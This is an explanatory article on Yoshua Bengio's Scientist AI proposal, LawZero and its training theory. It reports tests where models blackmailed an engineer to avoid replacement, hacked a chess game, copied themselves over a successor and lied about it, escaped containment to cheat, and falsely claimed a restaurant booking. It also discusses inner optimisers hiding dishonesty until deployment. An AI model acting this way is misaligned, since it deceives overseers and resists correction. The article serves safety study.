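# Yoshua Bengio's comparison of Scientist AI to a psychologist who understands a psychopath

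## What did Bengio say, and what was the comparison meant to convey?

Scientist AI is a proposed form of artificial intelligence that would be trained to explain and predict the world rather than to imitate or please people. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed it, and in June 2025 he launched a nonprofit research organisation, LawZero, to build it. In *Introducing LawZero*, the blog post that announced the organisation, Bengio compared the system to a psychologist: "The psychologist can study a sociopath without acting like one."

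Bengio says today's developers are in effect training an actor to imitate or please people, including sociopaths. He asks the reader to imagine instead a system trained to work as a psychologist does, or a scientist of any other kind, by trying to understand people and whatever might harm them. He wants this system to explain and predict harmful behavior without imitating it. An actor and a psychologist may know a violent man equally well, but the actor uses that knowledge to perform his words and gestures, while the psychologist uses it to explain why he behaves as he does and perhaps to predict what he will do next.

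Bengio used the word "sociopath", and no English-language post, talk or interview has turned up in which he uses "psychopath" in the comparison. The two words are near-synonyms in everyday speech, and the comparison means the same with either. Psychologists do have a standard instrument for psychopathy, a checklist by the Canadian forensic psychologist Robert Hare, whereas "sociopath" is a looser popular label. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* in The Common Reader points out that even "psychopath" is often used as shorthand.

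Press coverage of the launch stayed close to the post. Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *Godfather of AI Alarmed as Advanced Systems Quickly Learning to Lie, Deceive*, quoted the sentences about the actor and the sociopath word for word. The Guardian described a "psychologist" that predicts bad behaviour. The German technology site heise, in *AI pioneer Bengio founds organization for AI safety*, kept the sociopath and added that current AI models adopt such behaviour automatically. That claim goes further than the post, which only includes sociopaths among the people an actor might imitate or please.

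### Bengio and LawZero

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, in which a neural network finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules written by engineers. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. For most of his career he promoted the benefits of AI. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum's podcast that his view had changed three years earlier when, after some months of trying ChatGPT, he began to wonder what life his one-year-old grandchild would have in twenty years. In March 2025 he stepped down as scientific director of Mila, the Montreal laboratory he had co-founded, to work more directly on the risks of AI.

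LawZero takes its name from the "zeroth law" in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or, by doing nothing, allow it to come to harm. Booth (2025) reports in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy* that the organisation began with nearly $30 million from philanthropic backers, including Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, and compares this with the roughly $200 billion that the technology giants had spent on AI the year before. In September 2026, The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* that the governments of Canada and Germany had given LawZero CAN$300 million. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he had felt "desperate" three years before but was now "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals.

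### Where unchosen goals come from

The comparison is aimed at agents, meaning systems that choose their outputs or actions to bring about some outcome. A program that plans and books a trip is an agent, unlike one that only estimates whether a tumour is malignant. Most of the large AI companies are working hard on agents because a system that can complete a long task can do paid work.

Bengio's launch post cites three incidents as early warnings. Claude 4, an Anthropic model, chose in a test to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced by a newer version. Another model, facing certain defeat at chess, hacked the computer to win. A third, on learning that it was about to be replaced, secretly copied its own code into the system where the new version would run. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), a talk given two months earlier, describes in more detail what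 appears to be the third incident, an experiment by the testing organisation Apollo Research. The model found the news of its replacement in its input files, wrote out a plan to copy itself over its successor and did so. When the human in charge asked what had happened, it replied that it did not know.

These tests were contrived. Booth remarked at the time that such experiments "almost beg the AI to misbehave", for instance by telling it to pursue its goal at all costs. That objection was fair in June 2025 but is weaker now. By September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* could cite a series of serious incidents from the preceding months in which agents had broken out of their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had tried to avoid detection while doing so.

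His explanation starts with how developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text written mostly by people. It trains on a large fraction of everything ever digitised, and learns both what people know and how a person would react in a given situation. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries things out, and training gradually adjusts the network to make behaviour judged good more likely and behaviour judged bad less likely. Developers use this stage to get models to reason at length before they answer, complete tasks with software tools, and respond in ways that human raters approve of.

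The actor in the comparison closely matches this recipe. In the April talk, Bengio said that actors can imitate people and please them. He linked imitation to pretraining and pleasing to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human approval supplies the reward.

Bengio argues that either stage of training can leave a model with goals that nobody chose. The people who wrote the training text had goals of their own, and the wish to stay alive appears throughout human writing, so a model that imitates that writing may reproduce that wish too. Reinforcement learning can have a similar result. Continuing to operate helps with almost any goal, so a system that has become good at reaching goals has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its task. Rewarding approval adds another problem, because raters can approve of something false. In *Reflections by Yoshua Bengio* (2025), he gave the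 Canada School of Public Service the example of an AI system that was asked to reserve a restaurant table, found that the restaurant was full, and reported that it had the reservation.

It is debatable how much pretraining is to blame. When Bengio laid out this account on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, in April 2026, the host, Rob Wiblin, was surprised that he gave imitation such prominence, given how much effort companies now spend on making models into agents with explicit goals. Bengio answered with "peer-preservation", the finding that some models act against their instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He said that protecting another system does not obviously help a model earn reward or finish its own task, but is a very human thing to do. This evidence is only suggestive, and Bengio presents his accounts of these causes as hypotheses. He also cautions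 that saying a system "seeks" something is shorthand for saying it behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, and that the argument does not require the system to be conscious.

### The idea before and after the launch post

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) stated the idea literally, before Bengio made the comparison, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a white paper from February 2025. They separate intelligence, which includes understanding one's environment, from agency, which they define as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and they propose to build intelligence without agency. Scientists can model agents such as humans, they write, and this "does not require the modeler themselves to be an agent". Their training objective is meant to let Scientist AI understand dangerous agents, which correspond to the psychopath in the comparison,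 and predict what they will do. These include agents that deceive people or seize control of their own reward mechanism.

The psychologist came in with the April talk, and at that point there was no sociopath. Bengio's psychologist looked at ordinary people and tried to work out why they said what they said. The June post gave the psychologist a dangerous subject, and with it a reason for the public to care. In the 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours he went back to the earlier emphasis. A psychologist who wants to know why a person said something, he explained there, does not simply believe it, but looks for the psychological or cultural factors that led the person to say it. If many people state that the Earth is flat, Scientist AI should conclude that a group of people hold or profess that belief, and should look for whatever explains this best alongside everything else known about the planet.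 (How training might produce that habit is a separate matter, and a technical one.)

Bengio has used the comparison to illustrate two kinds of detachment. In the launch post, the psychologist does not adopt the subject's behavior, and in the 2026 interview, the psychologist does not adopt the subject's beliefs. Bengio needs both because a system that never behaved like a sociopath but believed everything a sociopath told it would be a poor judge of danger.

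A psychologist cannot illustrate the absence of goals, because psychologists have goals of their own. Bengio said in the April talk that understanding and agency come together in people, and that Scientist AI is an attempt to separate them. The launch post accordingly describes a "selfless idealized and platonic scientist", someone who does not exist. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk published that November, used a better image for this part of the idea, the laws of physics: "They don't care about you, they don't care about me." A very good simulator of those laws would show what follows from a given state of the world and would have no preference among the outcomes. His ideal scientist in that talk is a theorist who tries to make sense of data that others have collected, since planning an experiment already means acting on the world.

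The related image of a weather model that forecasts rain without caring whether it rains came from Wiblin, and Bengio doesn't seem to have used a climate model among his own images. Bengio accepted Wiblin's description but added that he could have communicated the point about agency better. The weather model and the falling stone both convey indifference, but they are less helpful for explaining predictions about people. Weather and stones don't lie, while much of what Scientist AI would have to learn from consists of human statements, some of them dishonest. Of these images, only the psychologist involves a subject who may lie.

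### Three claims in one comparison

Taken at full strength, the comparison asserts three things, and each could be false while the others were true.

One point of the comparison is that a system can model harmful behaviour without adopting it. Criminologists and crime novelists do this routinely. It is less obvious that a machine can, because the most successful way so far to teach computers about human conduct has been to have them produce human-like text, much as an actor imitates a character. Bengio claims that another way of training can yield the same knowledge in the form of explanations and probabilities.

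Another claim is that the system doing the modelling can be without any goals, good or bad. This is much stronger, because a system could avoid copying any sociopath it had studied and still have goals, such as to go on running or to have people believe its predictions. The launch post describes the aim as an AI that is "completely non-agentic" and keeps no memory from one question to the next. Sigal Samuel described it as an AI with "no goals of its own" in the introduction to an interview for Vox, *He's the godfather of AI. Now, he has a bold new plan* (2025). The psychologist comparison doesn't support this claim, for the reason already given, so it has to rest on the mathematics of the training.

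The remaining claim is that people can use the predictions safely. LawZero's main near-term plan is a guardrail, a check between an untrusted agent and the world. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each action the agent proposes would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Bengio told the World Economic Forum that people would choose the threshold, much as they refuse permission for a nuclear plant when the chance of an accident is too high. In his April talk, he also compared the guardrail to a prison guard. The prisoner may be deceptive but the guard must not be, and this kind of guard needs no goals, only a good understanding of what actions lead to. Honesty is not enough, however, because the estimates must also be right about actions that a clever agent may have picked because they look harmless. A person with bad intentions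 could also use the same predictor to find out which actions would work.

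## How would a machine study harmful behaviour without imitating it?

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a way for a system to learn from swindlers' writing without learning to talk like them. They would keep much the same text that language models train on but change how the data present each sentence and what the system has to predict. The paper is mainly about the predictor, the core of Scientist AI, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the predictor returns 0.05. A chatbot instead computes the probability that a particular word comes next.

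### From sentences to records

The first step is to relabel the raw text, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. A program would turn each item into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements become factual observations. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. Tweets are communication acts, and Bengio explained in his November 2025 talk that claims in scientific papers are too. Such a record is almost certainly true even if the
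 statement it reports is false. If a swindler writes "you can trust me", the dataset records only that he wrote it.

Verified facts and records of what people said have visibly different syntax, and a user can later ask questions in either. The user can then ask "Would this man say the money is safe?" and "Is the money safe?" and get a separate answer to each. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the verified facts, mostly computer-checked proofs and the outputs of programs, matter less for their content than for their grammar. The system doesn't need theorems to understand human psychology, but it does need examples of how to express that something is true rather than that somebody said it. He said he could not train a Scientist AI without any verified facts.

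Relabelling alone wouldn't prevent imitation, because a system that learned only to predict communication acts would still learn what people tend to say, along with who said it and when. Bengio and colleagues therefore add latent variables, which are facts the system has to infer because nobody observes them directly. Whenever a record shows that someone asserted X, the training procedure must include "X is true" among the latent variables that might explain the assertion. A component called the Explainer proposes others, such as the speaker's intentions. The predictor must give each one a probability, though it doesn't have to settle whether X is true. Training then adjusts those probabilities according to how well they account for what people said and how well they fit together.

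The target of all this is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a statement deserves after one has updated one's prior assumptions on all the data. In symbols:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement, x the context, D_n the dataset of n records and P_0 the prior, which favours explanations with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero when the predictor matches this posterior on every question and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly over everything language can express, so a real predictor would only approximate it. The paper's accuracy arguments apply in the limit of ample data and computing power.

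### What a seller's word is worth

Suppose, for example, that a seller says an investment is safe. Before hearing this, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the investment being safe. A fraudster would say "safe" with probability 0.9 whether or not the investment is safe. An honest seller would say it with probability 0.9 if the investment is safe and 0.1 if it isn't. Other evidence puts the probability that this seller is a fraudster at 0.95.

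If the investment is safe, both kinds of seller say so with probability 0.9. If it isn't, the probability of hearing "safe" is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.86. The two cases are equally likely, so the model's overall probability of hearing "safe" is 0.88. Safe investments contribute 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, of that. Bayes' rule therefore gives a probability of 0.45 / 0.88, or 0.51, that an investment is safe when the seller says it is. The model can predict the sales pitch with some confidence, but hearing it only raises the probability that the investment is safe from 0.5 to 0.51.

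| Probability that the seller is a fraudster, beforehand | Probability of hearing "safe" | Probability that the investment is safe, having heard it | Probability that the seller is a fraudster, having heard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

The same words are informative when they come from a more trustworthy seller. In both cases, they also make it slightly more likely that the seller is a fraudster, because fraudsters say "safe" more often than honest people do. An imitator that had learned from such sellers would repeat the claim, and would do so more often if its data contained more fraudsters.

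The figures have to agree however one calculates them. Splitting the cases by type of seller, for instance, gives 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5, which is again 0.88. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of whether ordinary language models have this consistency, points out that without it, a predictor's answers depend on how one breaks up the question. Bengio and colleagues want the training objective to penalise such disagreements.

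The example is easy because the numbers are given. A real system would have to estimate how common fraud is and how fraudsters talk, using records made up largely of people's statements, including those of fraudsters.

The predictor also keeps the ability to imitate, since 0.88 is a forecast of what the seller will say. Bengio acknowledged in the November talk that a user who asks what somebody would say gets the same thing as from a language model before its later training. According to the July paper, ordinary next-word prediction could in principle be recovered from an accurate predictor. LawZero's statement that the predictor "never learns to imitate" deceptive patterns in human writing is too strong if it means that the system couldn't produce them, because a system that can forecast a swindler's next sentence has what it needs to write it. It is more defensible to say that the predictor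 imitates only when someone asks it to, while a question in the factual syntax gets an answer about the world. This claim still supports the comparison with a psychologist, who may also be able to imitate a patient.

### What ordinary models take from their training text

There is now a good deal of evidence on the "actor" half of Bengio's contrast. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it further training on a narrow set of examples that contained only insecure computer code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with many other kinds of data. In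 one experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

In a more carefully designed study, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. They left out test items from the same subject area as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no effect, which suggests that the content of the answers was the cause. Domingues and colleagues also warn that the rates in earlier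 studies depend heavily on the choice of questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned, so a figure like 40.7 per cent deserves some caution.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. The explanation closest to Bengio's actor analogy comes from Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening a single such feature in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and steering features in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the text behind these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. On this account, fine-tuning brings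 out a character that the model had already learned in pretraining.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning gradually damages the internal structures that had kept the model aligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that something already present in the model matters, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

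All of these experiments intervene after pretraining, the stage that Bengio blames for imitation. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examined pretraining itself by comparing four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was pretrained on roughly 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The added documents made up about one per cent of the training text. The researchers then tested the models on scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action. In one, an assistant designing its successor could make the new system loyal to its developers' goals or to the assistant's own. Some questions were drawn from articles and others from textbooks, and the researchers had generated training documents about scenarios similar to those in the article questions only.

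| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points on familiar scenarios and made no difference on the others. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed neutral discussion, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on text about misbehaviour. The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it persisted through later training. With a system prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the fully trained model whose data included text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent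 for the one trained on ordinary web text. Oddly, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one.

Many of the added documents were research papers, news reports and textbook chapters. They described misbehaviour from the outside, as a psychologist would, but the model still became slightly more likely to choose it on the familiar scenarios. LawZero cites a similar finding by Anthropic that training a model on text mentioning undesirable behaviour makes the model more likely to reproduce it.

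Bengio's description of the actor is therefore fairly accurate, although it makes ordinary models sound cruder than they are. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin objected that these models mostly reject conspiracy theories despite being trained on many of them. Bengio agreed, except when the models are playing a believer, but pointed to biases that most people share, which the models do learn.

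None of these experiments tests Scientist AI, the psychologist in Bengio's comparison. Every model in them, including the controls, first learned by predicting the next piece of text. None of the experiments relabelled the data as communication acts, put "X is true" among the explanations or trained a model towards a Bayesian posterior. They varied the text the models learned from and then observed how the models behaved. If anything, the results of Tice and colleagues lend some support to giving models better behaviour to imitate, which would be easier than Bengio's remedy.

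### Psychology has few verified facts

The main objection to the method is that few verified facts are available about people like the psychopath in the comparison. Mathematics and programming can supply verified facts in any quantity. The evidence about a violent man consists of his own account, his sister's, a psychiatrist's notes and perhaps a court judgment, and nearly all of it would enter the data as communication acts rather than as verified facts. A system might learn from theorems and programs what it means for something to be true, and still not clearly understand what "he intends to hurt her" means as a statement of fact.

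More data would not fully solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues treat intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the system can only infer their probability. They argue that a well-trained predictor would get the posterior right, for instance whether the probability that the man means harm, given the data, is below 0.6. But that posterior can still be wrong about whether he does mean harm if the evidence is thin or the prior is bad.

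Bengio and colleagues reply that, under the rule about latent variables, the predictor must put a probability on the claim itself each time somebody makes a claim about a person, so it is trained on the factual syntax even where no verified facts exist. They add that true facts make for compact explanations. If a man did threaten his colleagues, that one fact helps to explain three complaints, a resignation and his own careful denial, which would otherwise need separate explanations. Training that favours compact explanations should then favour facts about the world over a catalogue of who said what. Because the same words appear in both syntaxes, they also expect the meaning that the system learns in one domain to carry over to others.

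The argument from economy is open to doubt. In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on artificial text of mixed quality to find out when they come to favour correct statements. He concluded that training favours whatever is shorter and more consistent, and that this leads to the truth only when the false alternatives are harder to compress. His models were ordinary text predictors without a separate factual syntax, so the result doesn't refute the proposal. But falsehoods in psychology can be very consistent. A practised manipulator tells lies that fit together, and a society can share a mistaken theory of why people turn violent. Bengio and colleagues answer that a wrong interpretation will generally fail to fit all the related evidence, but this assumes that the data contain enough contrary evidence.

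Bengio has described two ways in which the transfer to psychology could fail. He told 80,000 Hours that the system might lack confidence and return probabilities far from 0 and 1, which he would welcome as honest. In the November talk, he raised the more worrying possibility that the meaning of a latent variable could drift during training. He had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out. For example, "He is dangerous" might come to mean something closer to "people would call him dangerous". The predictor would then give a confident answer to the wrong question and, in effect, go back to repeating what people say.

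The July paper treats the transfer as an assumption that experiments must validate. It proposes asking about the same claim in both syntaxes and checking that answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation. It also proposes testing the factual syntax on kinds of statement that appear in the training data mostly as communication acts, as most statements about people's minds do.

### What exists so far

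The paper sets out requirements for the relabelling but gives no finished algorithm. It is also unclear which statements count as factual observations. The paper's definition covers measurements, computed outputs and proven statements, but its own example is "The Earth orbits the Sun", and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are true, but scientists inferred them from a great many observations. Somebody has to decide which conclusions are secure enough to count, and the paper allows the designers to do so. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors wouldn't make much difference. That is easier to accept for astronomy than for psychology, where it is harder to tell which findings are secure.

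In the same interview, Bengio described two kinds of experiment. In the first, LawZero would use the relabelled data and the new objective to train small models from scratch, each with fewer than about 10 billion weights (the adjustable numbers in a network). It would then compare the honesty chiefly, but also the ability, of each model with that of an ordinary open model of the same size trained on the same text. In the second, LawZero would use the new method to fine-tune a larger existing model, preferably one that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Bengio hopes deception will decrease steadily during fine-tuning, without a loss of ability.

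Fine-tuning is much cheaper and starts from a more capable model, but it gives up the mathematical guarantees, which require training from scratch. Bengio thinks it will probably work anyway. Experiments by Tice and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because what their models learned in pretraining still influenced their behaviour after later training. For the same reason, success with a fine-tuned model would be encouraging but would not show what a predictor that never learned to imitate would be like.

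LawZero has already run into a practical difficulty in interpreting benchmark scores. Bengio said that most open models score lower on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, and he suspects that their developers fitted them too closely to those tests. A lower score after Scientist AI training would therefore not show that the method itself had made the model less capable.

On 25 November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experimental paper. In it, Fornasiere and colleagues show that ordinary language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect and locate disturbances that researchers apply to the models' internal activity. The page listed no results from a trained Scientist AI, either built from scratch or fine-tuned from an existing model.

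## Can a system understand goals and have none of its own?

A psychologist can understand a psychopath's goals without sharing them, but she still has goals of her own, so the comparison does not support the claim that Scientist AI would have none. In his November 2025 talk, Bengio said that understanding and desire are tied together in people, and he gave this as a reason not to model AI on human intelligence.

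His case for a machine without goals is a separate argument about training, and it uses "goal" very broadly. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, defines a system as goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not, but it becomes goal-directed if its designers artificially give one class double weight. Agency is a matter of degree under this definition, and it depends on a system's intelligence, its goal-directedness and the range of actions open to it. LawZero wants Scientist AI to be highly intelligent, with very little goal-directedness and a very narrow range of actions.

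### Training that ignores consequences

The main safeguard is consequence-invariance, the requirement that training never favours a predictor for what its predictions would cause in the world. This requirement matters even when training rewards only accuracy, because a prediction can change the event it is about.

Suppose a model forecasts whether a bank will fail within a month, and the bank's depositors read the forecast. If the model publishes 10 per cent, they stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.10. If it publishes 95 per cent, they withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95. Either forecast would be correct once published, but the expected squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the first and 0.0475 for the second. A developer who tested both versions of the model on similar banks and kept the more accurate one would keep the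 version that makes banks more likely to fail. Over many rounds, this kind of selection would favour models that make the world easier to predict, even though nobody had asked for that.

Bengio and colleagues fix the dataset before training starts and score the predictor only on how closely it matches the Bayesian posterior for that dataset. Developers may not train it on the results of its own released predictions, reward it for effects it merely anticipates, or choose between saved versions by how well each did after release. They can include what happened after a release as ordinary records in a later dataset for a new training run. These rules would forbid the common commercial practice of trying two versions of a product on live users and keeping the better one.

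The predictor must still foresee the effects of its own forecasts, or it would mispredict whether the bank fails. Fornasiere and colleagues propose to ask it only hypothetical questions during training, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if it answered 95 per cent. Separate software, rather than the predictor, would then choose between the two self-consistent forecasts by written criteria that people can audit, for instance by releasing the safer one. The researchers acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

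Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Take any relabelling σ of future outcomes that leaves the past alone and preserves all the prior probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor Q and its relabelled twin σQ alike:

ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

Here ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}) is the probability that a training step turns predictor Q_{t−1} into predictor Q_t. An objective that rewarded a predictor for bringing about one of two equally probable futures would fail this test, because swapping the futures would change the score. The paper proves that the exact Bayesian posterior doesn't change under any such relabelling.

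One of the paper's examples shows how far the protection extends. A counter moves one step left or right at each turn, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. If left and right are otherwise symmetrical, a consequence-invariant predictor that pulls the counter towards +5 on one side must pull it equally towards −5 on the other. It therefore can't drive the counter to +5 from every position, but it could still drive it to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. How much the definition protects against in a real situation depends on how many such symmetries the situation has, which the paper doesn't analyse. Mirror images are clear for counters and coin flips but much harder to define for events such as a rigged election.

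The requirement also applies to the training process, not to every predictor it produces. A partly trained network will make lopsided errors, and Bengio and colleagues accept that it will almost certainly not be consequence-invariant. Training that never rewards steering could still accidentally produce a predictor that steers.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

A randomly initialised network has no coherent goals, and the Bayesian posterior at which training aims has none either, so Fornasiere and colleagues locate the danger in between. Real training always stops somewhere in between. For this reason Bengio and colleagues derive a bound that holds at every step of training:

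P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with releasing no answers. If randomly initialised networks are grouped into narrow bands by training loss, which measures their distance from the posterior, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band.

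If R_shell is 10^-12 and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 10^-9, or one in a billion. If C_bad is instead 10^12, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands is too. The hard part is showing that the two numbers are small, and according to the paper, nobody can compute either directly in practice.

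In his talk, Bengio used the board game Go to explain why he expects dangerous predictors to be rare. He said that about one move in 100 is good, and that a player needs to find a good move about 100 times to beat a reasonable opponent. Random play would do this with probability 0.01^100, or 10^-200. He proposes to measure agency by the negative logarithm of such probabilities, which here is about 664 bits. An AI would also need a long series of well-chosen outputs to overcome human resistance, so predictors capable of it should be an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors.

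Rarity under random choice is, by itself, weak evidence about trained systems. Winning Go programs are as rare as Bengio's calculation implies, but developers produce them routinely because their training rewards winning. In terms of the bound, that training has a C_bad of around 10^200, which cancels the rarity. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and the Scientist AI project depends on training to find one.

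The important question is whether training contains any signal that points towards the dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues argue that a search can't reliably find a needle in a haystack without some indication that it is getting closer, and that consequence-invariant training gives no such indication. This is a good reason to expect a much smaller C_bad than in Go, but it doesn't establish a value for C_bad or rule out that the signal for accuracy also happens to lead towards dangerous predictors.

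The argument for a small R_shell is geometric. A predictor answers an astronomically large number of possible questions, d, while a harmful plan depends on coordinated errors in a much smaller number, m. If the predictor's errors pointed in a random direction, on average a fraction m/d of their total squared size would fall on those m questions. If m is 10,000 and d is a billion, that is one part in 100,000. The probability of a much larger share shrinks exponentially as d grows.

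A single cause can produce many errors, however. In the paper's illustration, a Scientist AI guards a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But suppose a predictor fails to recognise that encouraging lonely people to drop their friends is harmful. This one blind spot could cause all 10,000 errors, and if one predictor in 100 had it, the share would be 10^-2. They would answer that a broad blind spot raises the training loss and so moves the predictor into a worse band. That helps, but it doesn't show how common blind spots are within the better bands. Random initialisation almost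 never yields a network that predicts well, so nobody can simply sample those bands and count the predictors with blind spots.

The chatbot case also shows that the bound is about danger rather than goals. A predictor with a blind spot counts as dangerous even though it has no goal, while a predictor with a harmless goal doesn't count as dangerous. Even a very small bound therefore wouldn't prove the literal claim that Scientist AI has no goals.

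### Could goals arise anyway?

One objection is that the best predictor may itself be a planner. To forecast something difficult, a system has to select evidence, decide which line of reasoning to pursue and know when to stop, and training for accuracy rewards making these choices well. A system that learned to choose its computations well for the sake of accuracy might then start choosing its outputs for the same purpose, for example by publishing the forecast that makes the bank's future easy to predict. If its ability to plan were general enough, it wouldn't need to have practiced steering the world during training.

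Bengio and colleagues reply that planning a forecast and planning an outcome have different effects on the score. A predictor that changes its answer to influence depositors departs from the posterior, so its loss rises, and nothing in the training offsets the increase. Where the system needs to search databases or run programs, they would put the planning into separate code that people can inspect. The reply works well against a predictor that tries to steer outcomes during training, because its loss would rise immediately, but it doesn't settle what happens if a predictor starts steering only after training.

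One worry is that a network trained to predict could contain an inner optimiser, a process that selects outputs to serve its own objective, which may differ from the one developers trained the network on. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected people for reproduction, yet people use contraception. An inner optimiser might predict honestly throughout training, because this keeps training from removing it, and then slant its answers toward its own objective once people rely on them. Its loss on the training questions would be the same as an honest predictor's.

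Bengio and colleagues answer that the bound is the same whatever causes the errors. Serious harm requires the network to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions, and they argue that such patterns are rare among predictors with the same loss. They also require training to give substantial weight to safety questions. Because the predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, it would have difficulty carrying out a long plan. Gradual training offers some further protection, because before a network could time its dishonesty perfectly, an earlier version would probably mistime it and make errors during training. Training would then weaken whatever had caused those errors.

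This makes an inner optimiser less likely but doesn't rule one out. A predictor that is dishonest on a small fraction of questions can have almost the same loss as an honest one, and the paper acknowledges that such local deviations remain possible within a band. The predictor's lack of memory offers limited protection, because the software around it may include earlier queries in the context, and a date in the question could be enough to show that training is over.

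A related difficulty is that a network's answers may leave out information the network contains. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. Training can correct a model's answers about things people can observe, but this doesn't guarantee that its other answers will match what it represents internally. For example, a predictor might represent a danger internally and still give a low probability of harm.

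Bengio doesn't claim to have solved this problem, but he thinks a partial solution is enough for safety. He treats the predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". He argues that its confident answers will be right with enough data and computing power, although it may answer "unknown" when it has the information to do better. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so he would ask whether its probability under the posterior lies in a given range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. That question has a definite answer even when the harm is uncertain. If a guardrail blocks every action unless the predictor confidently answers that the risk is low, unnecessary "unknown" answers would make it less useful, but it would remain safe.

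The July paper adds that training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so it should also penalise a misleading argument in the predictor's stated reasoning. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words. The assurance about confident answers also holds only for the ideal system, and any network LawZero can build may sometimes be confidently wrong.

### Proofs and assumptions

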